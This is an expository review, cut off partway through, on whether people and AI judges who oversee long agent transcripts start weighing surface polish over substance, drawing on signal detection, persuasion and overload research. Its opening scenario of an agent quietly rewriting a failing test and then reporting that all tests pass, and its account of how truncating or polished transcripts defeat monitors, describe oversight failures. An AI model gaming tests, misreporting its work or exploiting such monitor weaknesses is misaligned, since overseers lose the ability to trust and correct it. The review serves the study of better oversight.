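# Whether Overseers Rely on Surface Impressions When AI Transcripts Are Long or Complex

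## What the question asks and what would answer it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and search the web, as well as answer in text. An overseer, usually a person but increasingly a second AI model, has to decide whether the agent's work is acceptable. Psychologists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have studied how well overseers make this decision as the amount of work grows, and whether an overseer with too much to read starts judging the work by how it looks.

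Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a payments service to a new database and comes back three hours later. The agent reports that the migration is complete, that every test passes and that it double-checked the refund logic. The work took about two thousand steps, and in one of them the agent rewrote a test that kept failing. The developer can accept the work or send it back, but reading the whole transcript first would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

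An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A transcript is the written record of the trajectory, and a trace is the version, often a summary, that an interface shows the user. Substance means whether the work is correct, complete and within what the developer asked for. Surface cues are features that can vary while the substance stays the same, such as a tidy report, a confident tone or a mention of double-checking.

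Runs of this size exist. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. The median run took 2,347 steps. The average run used 27.2 million tokens (word fragments), but that count includes stored text that the model rereads, so the transcripts are much shorter. In everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works without interruption for a median of around 45 seconds, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed code change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

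*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. But people do not read everything an agent does, either. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, one of whom told them, "I don't read through every single thing it does". Some used the agent's plan, its test results or its closing summary as stand-ins for the work.

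Stand-ins are not always surface cues. A passing test suite is evidence about substance, though it is weaker if the agent has edited the tests. Even polish may accompany correctness in ordinary work, and an overseer can then reasonably give it some weight. The worry is what happens when polish and correctness don't go together.

### Two claims

People who worry about long transcripts often run two claims together. One is that overseers become less accurate as transcripts get longer. The other is that surface cues then gain weight in the verdict relative to substance. The first can be true while the second is false, and a simple model shows how:

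$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{accept}) = a(L) + b(L)\,S + c(L)\,C$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance of acceptance has a logit of 0 and an 80% chance a logit of 1.39. L is the length of the transcript. S is 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it is faulty. C is 1 if the transcript is polished and 0 if it is plain. The term a is the overseer's readiness to accept plain, faulty work, b is the weight of substance, and c is the cue weight, which is the effect of polish on the verdict when substance stays the same. The values of a, b and c may all change with length.

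The strong form of the second claim is that c, the cue weight, rises with length. This is roughly what dual-process theories of persuasion predict, since they hold that people rely on easy cues when they cannot think a message through. In the weak form, c stays constant and b falls, so polish decides more cases. Suppose polish multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.7. An overseer who understands a short transcript might accept unpolished faulty work 5% of the time, and polish would raise that to 8%. For an overseer who cannot follow a long transcript and accepts half of all unpolished work, sound or faulty, polish would raise the rate from 50% to 63%. The cue weight is the same in both cases, but polish changes four times as many verdicts in the second.

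If an overseer's verdicts only become more random on long transcripts, b and c will both shrink, because randomness pulls every difference towards zero. The ratio of c to b is therefore worth reporting alongside c for the second claim.

In this example with invented numbers, every transcript is faulty, and half are plain and half polished. The overseer flags 80% of the short plain transcripts and 70% of the short polished ones. For long transcripts, the example uses two different hypothetical overseers.

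| Faulty transcripts | Flagged when plain | Flagged when polished | Average flagged | Effect of polish on acceptance, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 70% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Long, even decline | 50% | 40% | 45% | 0.41 |
| Long, polish takes over | 70% | 20% | 45% | 2.23 |

Both long cases average 45%, so a study that compared only accuracy on short and long transcripts would find the same 30-point drop for each and could not distinguish them. In the even decline, polish lowers detection by ten points, as it does on short transcripts, and its effect shrinks slightly on the log-odds scale. In the other case, the effect of polish roughly quadruples.

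The two overseers also need different remedies. Removing the polish from long transcripts would bring the second overseer back to 70%, close to the level for short, plain ones. It would raise the first only to 50%, so that overseer would still need help finding the faults.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The example includes only faulty transcripts, so S never varies and b, the weight of substance, cannot be estimated. An overseer who flags fewer faults may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or more willing to approve anything.

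Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for the oversight of AI. Let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty transcripts that the overseer rejects, and FA the false-alarm rate, the share of correct ones that the overseer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

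$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart faulty and correct work look to the overseer. The criterion, k, is how much sign of trouble the overseer wants before rejecting, and it measures response bias: the higher it is, the more the overseer leans towards approval. (Textbooks usually call it c, which in the model above is already the weight of polish.)

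Suppose an overseer rejects 80% of faulty short transcripts and 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a k of 0.22. On long transcripts, the overseer rejects only 50% of faulty ones. This 30-point drop could reflect worse discrimination or greater leniency, depending on how many correct transcripts the overseer now rejects. If the overseer rejects 33% of them, d′ has fallen to 0.44 while k is still 0.22, so the overseer can barely tell good work from bad. If the overseer rejects 1.7% of them, d′ is still 2.12 but k has risen to 1.06, so the overseer discriminates as well as before but has become more lenient.

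In the model, b does the work of d′, and polish shifts the criterion from one transcript to the next. The strong form of the second claim then comes to this: polish shifts the criterion further when the transcript is long. (Polish could also hide faults without helping correct work much. That would lower sensitivity itself, and the model would need a further term for S and C together.)

A single accuracy score hides all of this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations of AI assistance on these grounds when they report only accuracy and agreement with the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with AI overseers, whose accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 as the accompanying traces grew more detailed, while their sensitivity held up.

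An experiment needs correct transcripts, and they cannot be too easy to recognize as correct. The evidence comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watch over long periods. Performance declines during a watch, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate depends on both sensitivity (how well people distinguish targets from harmless items) and criterion (how willing they are to respond). Measuring false alarms helps separate the two only if people make some. When the harmless items are obviously harmless, false alarms start at zero, so a growing reluctance to respond shows up only as missed targets and looks like lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field, describes a test by Thomson and colleagues in which people picked out words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, which were words for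 creatures without four legs. On the targets and lures alone, people's willingness to respond still shifted over time, but their sensitivity did not decline. The equivalent for agent transcripts would be correct runs containing something that looks wrong at first, such as a test that the agent changed for a good reason.

Leaning towards approval is also not an error in itself. The formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* for the best threshold, translated to transcripts, is

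$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{faulty})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

where the V terms are the values of accepting correct work and of catching a fault, and the C terms are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. The overseer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely under a fault as under correct work. If nine runs in ten are correct and the stakes are even, β* is 9, and a lenient overseer is right to be lenient. If catching a fault matters nine times as much as sparing correct work, it drops to 1. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result for people taking advice, who do better with a bias towards acceptance when the AI is more accurate than they are. Longer runs may well fail more often, though; the best agents Desai and colleagues tested completed fewer than 30% of their projects. In that case the right threshold falls with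 length, and overseers ought to become more suspicious of long runs.

### Other reasons for missing faults

Suppose overseers do approve more faulty work when transcripts are long. Surface cues are one possible reason among several.

The overseer may never find the evidence. Our developer, for example, may not open the step at which the agent rewrote the test. Model judges, which are language models that score other models' work, can miss evidence too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a judge whose input includes only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript over 12,000 characters. If the only sign of a fault is in the omitted text, the judge cannot use it, however well it resists being swayed by polish. In the model, b falls and c stays the same, which is the weak form of the second claim. The weak form therefore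 describes a result without identifying its cause. Experimenters could test whether failure to find the evidence was the cause by showing the overseer the decisive passage and checking whether detection recovers.

An overseer who finds and reads the decisive passage may still give it too little weight because hundreds of routine, irrelevant steps surround it. This dilution also lowers b, but it should persist when the experimenters highlight the passage and keep adding filler around it.

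A general drift towards approval would look different from reliance on surface impressions, because overseers would accept more work of every kind, whether correct or faulty, plain or polished. Vigilance research offers a precedent. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the decline in detections during a watch occurs because people adopt a stricter standard for reporting a target, for reasons of motivation and effort, while their perception stays intact. An overseer who adopted a stricter standard for reporting faults would approve more work.

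Habituation may lead someone who has clicked "approve" forty times today to click it again with less thought. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review can degrade when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried. This effect depends on the number of earlier requests and may not depend on the length of the current transcript. Because the two rise together when an agent asks permission at every step, an experiment has to vary them separately, or at least randomise the order in which overseers see short and long work.

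These explanations can also combine with the one about surface cues. A polished, confident summary might persuade the developer to stop reading and so miss the evidence. A record of which passages each overseer opened, and when they stopped reading, would help to show this in a way that verdicts alone would not.

### The ideal experiment

The cleanest test would vary length, polish and correctness independently. Experimenters would start with pairs of transcripts on the same task, one correct and one with a single known fault. They would produce each in short and long versions, and write each version in both plain and polished prose, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged, for a total of eight versions per task. Each overseer would see only one version of a given task and would accept or reject it. Comparing correct with faulty work would give b at each length, and comparing polished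 with plain prose would give c. The second claim depends on how c, and its ratio to b, change from short to long transcripts.

If every paragraph of the polished version is polished, a long transcript contains more polish than a short one, which might explain a larger effect. Restricting the polish to a closing summary of fixed size avoids this problem. The fault's position should vary between early, middle and late, because people and models may skim different parts. A fixed time limit leaves less time per page for longer transcripts, so some overseers should get time in proportion to length.

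The experiment would also need roughly 550 independent verdicts in each of the four faulty cells to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the cue weight from the 0.54 in the example. An effect as large as the one in the table would show up with 100 per cell.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) traces the difficulty of oversight to both the volume and the complexity of what agents do. These can vary separately, though most discussion treats them as one thing. An agent that renames a variable in two thousand files leaves a long transcript that is easy to judge, while a ten-line change to an encryption routine may be too hard for most readers to judge. Complexity here means how many separate facts an overseer must hold in mind at once to see the fault, and how much expertise that takes. Running time does not measure complexity, since, as Anthropic notes, a more capable model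 may finish the same work sooner. Anthropic also distinguishes its own figures from those of the evaluation group METR, which rates a task by how long a person would need for it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found no general rule that longer outputs are harder for model judges to assess.

Length and complexity are hard to separate in records of real use. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. In an experiment, researchers can assign the tasks themselves. They could lengthen a transcript with genuine but irrelevant steps while keeping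 the reasoning needed to spot the fault the same. In another condition, they could make that reasoning harder without changing the length.

The design by Chen and colleagues comes closest so far. They gave five AI overseers 19 restaurant recommendations to check, each in a correct and a faulty version, and varied the trace from nothing to a detailed account that claimed to have verified the requirement the faulty choice broke. Correctness and apparent rigour therefore varied independently. Some overseers rejected more correct work when the trace was more detailed, so a cue weight can be negative. But the more rigorous-looking traces were also longer. Chen and colleagues argue plausibly from the pattern of results that length alone was not responsible, but the design cannot show whether a given cue's influence changes with length. The customer review that exposed each fault was also always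 on the screen, among a handful of others, and they name a version with buried errors as the natural next test.

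## Persuasion experiments with distraction and complex messages

Since the 1970s, social psychologists have studied what people rely on when they cannot or do not care to think a message through. Typically, they give students a message in favour of some policy and vary both the quality of its arguments and a feature that has little to do with them, such as the speaker's credentials. They then measure how far the students agree. In the model above, argument quality represents substance and the other feature is the surface cue. Such an experiment can show b falling, c rising, or both.

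### Two theories

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people weigh the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, changes their attitude without that scrutiny. Elaboration is the amount of careful thought a person gives to information relevant to the issue, and it ranges from none to complete. It depends on motivation, such as whether the issue affects the person, and on ability, which is reduced when the message is hard to understand or the person is distracted. Someone who wants to get the answer right but lacks the ability to assess the arguments may have to fall back on cues.

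The sixth of the model's seven postulates makes the main prediction that, as motivation or ability falls, cues become "relatively more important determinants of persuasion". The word "relatively" makes this compatible with both the strong and the weak form of the claim about surface cues. In their critique *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) quote the model's proponents stating the strong form, a trade-off in which more elaboration increases the impact of arguments and reduces the impact of cues.

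The second theory, the heuristic-systematic model, grew out of Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). Systematic processing means analysing all the information that seems relevant. Heuristic processing means applying a simple learned rule, such as "experts can be trusted", to a small part of it. This model also predicts that people rely on such rules when they lack the capacity or motivation to analyse the information. But it deals more with cases where both kinds of processing happen at once. A cue may add to the effect of the arguments, be outweighed by them, or bias how people interpret them. In a 1989 version, Chaiken and colleagues added that when an issue matters to people, they may look harder for both cues and arguments.

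*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) discusses the rule of thumb that length implies strength. People who follow it will find long messages more persuasive than short ones, and will often miss differences in quality, which take careful reading to detect.

### Distraction

In the classic test of ability, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to strong or weak arguments while recording where an X flashed on a screen. Distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less so. The usual explanation is that a distracted listener has fewer thoughts about the message, and so raises fewer objections to a weak argument and finds less to like in a strong one.

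This shows that distraction reduced the influence of argument quality. It does not seem to have made people more agreeable in general, because agreement with the strong arguments fell. But the experiment did not also vary a surface cue, so it cannot show whether distraction increased the influence of such cues. Kruglanski and Thompson call results like this "inferred interactions", because people assume, without having tested a cue, that distraction would have preserved or increased its influence.

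Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people are more likely to accept a statement when a second task demands their attention. They took from Spinoza the idea that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a separate, effortful step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone then sounded and participants had to press a button. Participants later correctly identified 55% of the false statements when they had not been interrupted, but only 35% when they had. The interruption made almost no difference to their memory for true statements.

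A second study, *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, used a task closer to a real judgment. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false, and then recommended a prison term. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and milder for others. This made little difference to the terms recommended by people who read without distraction. Those who had to watch for certain digits while reading recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about 6 when they made it sound milder.

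The experimenters told these participants which statements were false, so the participants did not have to detect anything. Load made them use that knowledge less, which shifted their judgments only towards belief. Here too, participants relied less on substance, and there was no separate surface cue for them to rely on more.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, questioned whether people automatically drift towards belief. Learning that a monishna is not a star leaves a person with almost nothing to remember. Other statements are more informative when false. For example, we learn more about someone from hearing that they do not own a television than from hearing that they do. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity was informative, interruption no longer made people remember them as true. They concluded that people can understand a statement without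 believing it. This objection applies most directly to the experiment with invented facts about words. It is less clear that it explains the results on prison sentences.

### Motivation and the number of arguments

Most experiments that varied both arguments and cues lowered participants' motivation but not their ability to evaluate the arguments. Many were modeled on *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), in which students considered a proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The arguments were strong or weak, and their supposed author was either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a local high-school class. Students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments when the proposal would affect them, and mainly to the author when it would not.

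This study does show both effects, since people gave less weight to substance and more to a surface cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same with magazine advertisements that featured either famous athletes or ordinary citizens as endorsers. Students with little involvement in the product gave less weight to argument quality and more to the endorser than more involved students did.

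Petty and Cacioppo (1984) used the number of arguments as the cue, so their experiment bears closely on the question of length. Students read three or nine arguments for the exam, either all strong or all weak. *Top 10 reasons*, a later paper on persuasive arguments, gives examples of both. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. One weak argument was that requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. According to a Japanese-language summary of the study, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, the experimenters told some students that the exam would begin the next year and others that it would begin in ten years. They also chose strong and weak arguments that were about equally easy to understand.

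Students who thought the exam was ten years away agreed more when there were more arguments, whatever their quality. Students who expected to take the exam responded to quality instead. Adding strong arguments increased their agreement and adding weak ones reduced it, so the number of arguments had no overall effect on them. Adding weak arguments to a poor case therefore made it more persuasive to inattentive readers and less persuasive to attentive ones.

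In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, the number of arguments had the opposite role. Participants received either six arguments or two from a likable or unlikable communicator, and some expected to discuss the topic later. Those who expected a discussion changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the communicator's likability. The others responded to likability instead. The first group treated the number of arguments as content, which was reasonable because six decent arguments are better evidence than two, so whether length is a surface cue depends on what the extra material contains.

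The number of arguments has not always had an effect. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) again compared nine arguments with three, and made involvement high by letting students vote on the questions in their own final exam. It found no significant main effect on any measure. This result is not encouraging for the theory, but does not refute it, because under the theory number matters mainly to uninvolved readers.

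The evidence that involvement makes people more sensitive to argument quality is broader, though uneven. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly found that strong arguments persuaded people more when the outcome affected them. Weak arguments persuaded such people less, but this effect was somewhat inconsistent. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, also describes earlier results as "somewhat unstable", but reproduces the basic pattern in two new experiments. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project across many universities, tested the related prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, and did not find the effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then found it using materials they considered a better test of the theory. These studies tell us little about cues, since they concern the weight people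 give to arguments.

In another meta-analysis, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff disputed the trade-off between attention to arguments and attention to cues. Stiff proposed replacing Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model with Kahneman's account of attention, in which capacity can expand to meet demand, so attention to arguments need not reduce attention to cues. Stiff found support for two of the resulting hypotheses. Petty and Cacioppo's model does allow both to operate together at most points on the elaboration continuum, so the disagreement is partly about how strict the trade-off is.

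It is also unclear what "quality" means in these studies. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that Petty and Cacioppo's materials mix the strength of an argument with its valence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, define valence as how desirable the promised effects are and strength as how probable they are. They varied the two separately and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. A "weak" argument may therefore be sound but promise something people don't much want. Noticing that a promised effect is undesirable is a different skill from noticing an error, and is probably easier.

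### Complex testimony

Jurors are a better comparison than students reading about a distant exam, because they usually want to reach the right verdict, but they may be unable to follow the evidence. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested how jurors respond when this happens. They recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, aged 22 to 75 and all eligible for jury service, and showed them an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. Each side called one expert, and only the plaintiff's expert changed between versions of the video.

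He used technical terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis" in the complex version and spoke of liver disease in the simple one. The two versions had almost the same number of words, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed equivalent information. His credentials were either outstanding, with degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or respectable but modest. The defence expert always had strong credentials and always gave complex testimony.

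| Plaintiff's expert | Mock jurors | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Mean estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Simple testimony, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was complex, strong credentials multiplied the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff by about 6.6. They multiplied the odds by about 0.36 when it was simple, so the expert with modest credentials did better, but this difference was not statistically significant. The same cue had more influence when the material was harder to judge, which is the closest result in the persuasion literature to the strong form of the claim.

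The mock trial shows only that complexity led jurors to give a cue more weight. Cooper and colleagues never gave the plaintiff's expert a bad argument, so they could not measure whether complexity also made jurors less sensitive to the quality of the evidence. Other research gives reason to suspect that this sensitivity is low anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, an overview by a researcher in the field, concludes that juries, judges and attorneys are poor at evaluating expert evidence, and that cross-examination, which the mock trial did not include, only sometimes helps.

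The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. Cooper and colleagues give a p-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%. Those percentages correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives about .18 for those counts. The evidence for an interaction between complexity and credentials is stronger, but its p-value on the same counts is about .04, while they report less than .01. Part of that interaction comes from the unexpected advantage of the modest expert in the simple condition. The jurors also watched in 19 small groups, each of which saw a single version, so their judgments may not have been fully independent. The best evidence in the study is probably the probability estimates, which showed a clearer interaction (p < .001).

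Two further results complicate the explanation. Jurors answered about 7 of 10 factual questions correctly, and their scores did not differ between conditions. They evidently remembered what the expert had said, so if complexity interfered with anything, it was their evaluation of the testimony, unless the quiz was too easy to reveal a difference. Jargon may also have been a cue itself. When the expert had strong credentials, the complex testimony won more verdicts than simple testimony with the same content. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the credentials and the impressive language worked together, but note that this does not explain why the expert with modest credentials did so well with simple language.

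Other experiments provide some support. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991) in which an expert source was more persuasive than a non-expert when the message was hard to understand, while readers of an easy version relied on its content. They also cite Mackie and Worth (1989), who found that time pressure made people use mental shortcuts. An earlier experiment by Eagly made a message "complex" by putting its sentences in random order, which left nothing coherent to evaluate, whereas even the complex testimony in the mock trial made sense.

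The two versions of the mock trial were the same length, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of the amount of evidence. Cooper and colleagues treat the amount of evidence and the difficulty of each piece as separate problems, and suggest that notes or a transcript might help jurors with the amount but not the difficulty.

### When the cue is harder to process

Kruglanski and Thompson thought these experiments shared a flaw. They examined 13 influential studies from the two research programmes and judged that in every one the cue was easier to process than the arguments. The cue was also typically much shorter, such as a sentence about the author followed by a page of arguments, and it usually came first. Distracted or indifferent people might use whatever is brief and comes early, whether it is a cue or an argument.

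Their alternative, the unimodel, has a single process in which people draw conclusions from evidence. *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (Kruglanski, 2020) describes both kinds of persuasion as inferences. For example, someone who believes that a good ratio of quality to price makes a product worth buying can conclude that a product with such a ratio is worth buying. Someone who believes that experts are right can likewise conclude that a speaker is right because the speaker is an expert. On this view, persuasion depends on how relevant the evidence seems and how much work it takes to use.

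To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson used a long cue about the author's expertise. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a man who supported a comprehensive exam, and then read his letter. The expert version of the résumé listed work on university curricula, and the non-expert version listed work on physical education for children. The students then rated the exam on a scale from −4 to 4. When the exam would not affect them, the author's expertise made no reliable difference. When it would affect them, students who read the expert's résumé rated the exam 1.17 points higher than those who read the non-expert's. This is the opposite of the usual finding that involvement makes people ignore the source.

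A later experiment varied the length of the cue, which was the author's résumé. Half the students read the full résumé, and the other half read a two-sentence version of about 50 words. Half of each group also had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. All the students believed the exam would affect them. The table shows how much higher they rated the exam when the author was an expert.

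| Description of the author | No load | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | +1.09 | +1.86 |
| One-page résumé | +1.86 | −1.08 |

With the long résumé, load eliminated the advantage of expertise. The effect reversed to −1.08, but a similar reversal in an earlier experiment was not significant, so this one deserves little weight. With the short description, expertise continued to matter under load. Its effect was 1.09 without load and 1.86 with it, an increase that the strong form of the claim would predict but that was far from significant. Because load preserved the short cue's influence without reliably increasing it, the result fits the weak form at least as well. With about 16 students per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

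In their fourth experiment, Kruglanski and Thompson removed the cue. They gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Among students for whom the exam was ten years away, strong short arguments produced ratings 1.27 points higher than weak ones, while the strength of the long arguments made almost no difference. Among students who would soon face the exam, the difference was 0.20 points for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The short arguments therefore had the same pattern of effects as cues in earlier studies, even though they were substantive arguments.

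That result limits what we can conclude from the older experiments. They show that people with little motivation or capacity favour whatever is easy to use, which often includes surface cues. But these people should also favour good evidence when it is brief, and an elaborate show of expertise may have less effect on a reader who is too busy to take it in. The testimony experiment fits the unimodel as well as it fits the older theories, since a list of prestigious universities is much easier to understand than a description of liver pathology.

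The length of the cue cannot explain all the results. By Kruglanski and Thompson's own count, the cue and the arguments were about equally long in two of the 13 studies, including Ratneshwar and Chaiken's experiment with complex messages. But the cue in that experiment was easier to understand than the arguments, so it is still an example of people using the easier information.

The 1999 article drew fifteen commentaries, several by people who had developed the older theories, and Kruglanski and Thompson replied in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. An obvious defence of the elaboration likelihood model is its third postulate, which says that the same information can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. If students study a résumé carefully and draw conclusions from it, the résumé can count as an argument under the model. This defence preserves the theory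 but makes it harder to say in advance what counts as a cue. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison, sides with the elaboration likelihood model and concludes that the unimodel explains nothing the older model cannot.

The two sides also disagree about whether a cue can work by changing how people read the arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed in 1994 that a credible source can do this when the arguments are mixed or ambiguous, even among people who are trying to evaluate them. Kruglanski and Thompson checked for it by asking students to list what they had thought while reading. With the long résumé, expertise affected attitudes through thoughts about the exam in general and through new arguments the students came up with themselves. With the two-sentence description, expertise did work through their thoughts about the arguments in the letter, even though all of those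 students expected to face the exam and had a reason to read carefully.

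## Experiments on information overload

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers kept the message the same length and changed how much attention people gave it. Researchers studying information overload instead give more material to people who are trying to decide well, and check whether their decisions get worse.

### Consumer choice

In 1967, the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that people think better as they receive more information, up to a point, and worse beyond it, which gives an inverted U on a graph.

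Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, tested information overload with laundry detergent. Students chose among 4, 8 or 12 brands and saw 2, 4 or 6 facts about each, for a total of 8 to 72 facts. They also described their ideal detergent, and a choice counted as correct if it was the brand closest to that ideal. With more information, students felt more satisfied but made worse choices. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) ran a larger version with 192 housewives, and the results again tended to support a limit on how much information people can use.

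Jacoby and colleagues counted both more brands and more facts about each brand as more information. But adding brands can lower accuracy without overloading anyone, because someone who picks at random will be right 25% of the time with 4 brands and 8% of the time with 12. Russo (1974), in *More Information Is Better*, re-examined the data with this in mind and concluded, contrary to Jacoby and colleagues, that for a given number of brands, people chose better when they knew more about each one. Malhotra, Jain and Lagakos also found little sign of overload when they reanalysed the experiments in 1982.

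A new experiment that Malhotra published the same year gave better evidence for the falling side of the curve. Householders chose among 5 to 25 hypothetical houses, each described by 5 to 25 attributes. Their choices got worse with 10 or more houses, or with 15 or more attributes. But extra attributes also change the choice itself. In a passage quoted by York University, Fasolo, McClelland and Todd point out that with fewer attributes, more options are beaten outright by another. If two houses differ at random on each attribute, one of them will be better on every attribute half the time when there are two attributes, but only about 6% of the time when there are five. Malhotra's householders may have struggled because the extra attributes gave them more trade-offs to make, and not only because they had more to read.

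The curve is therefore a rough description at best. Mosteller (2007) notes in *Online Product Information Load* that the effects of the number of products and the number of facts vary by study and context. Jacoby concluded in 1984 that consumers can be overloaded but usually stop looking well before that happens.

People faced with a lot of information are selective about what they leave out. In a 1976 experiment on choosing an apartment, Payne found that people with two options compared them on most attributes, while people with six or twelve eliminated many after looking at only a few attributes and examined the rest more fully. *Consumer choice and information* (1983) likewise found that untrained people used simplifying strategies in complicated problems and seemed able to ignore information they did not need. This kind of selection works well when a quick check is enough to rule an option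 out, but less well for an overseer looking for one bad step in a transcript, because the steps that seem safe to skip may include the bad one.

### Too many options

In related work, researchers have studied whether too many options put people off choosing. In the best-known study, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24.

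*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The mean effect of having more options was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified some factors that might matter, but none that reliably produced overload.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman objected that an average is not very informative if large assortments help in some settings and hurt in others. In a 2015 meta-analysis, they concluded that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people do not know what they want, or they want to decide with little effort. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested several possible conditions across three studies with 598 participants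 and found that only having to justify the choice made a difference.

These experiments mostly measured whether people made a choice and how satisfied they were, so they provide little evidence about accuracy. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that more material is harmful by itself.

### The dilution effect

The idea that irrelevant material dilutes relevant evidence comes from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). They first asked one group of people which facts about a student were useless for predicting grades, such as the number of plants the student kept. Other participants then predicted a student's GPA. Those who knew only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made extreme predictions. Those who also read the useless facts made predictions closer to the average.

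Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated this with 160 students and added conditions. Some participants received extra facts that supported or contradicted the information about study hours. Half the participants expected to explain their judgments in a recorded interview, and the others knew their answers were confidential. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from a typical grade of 3.0.

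| Information about the student | Confidential | Had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

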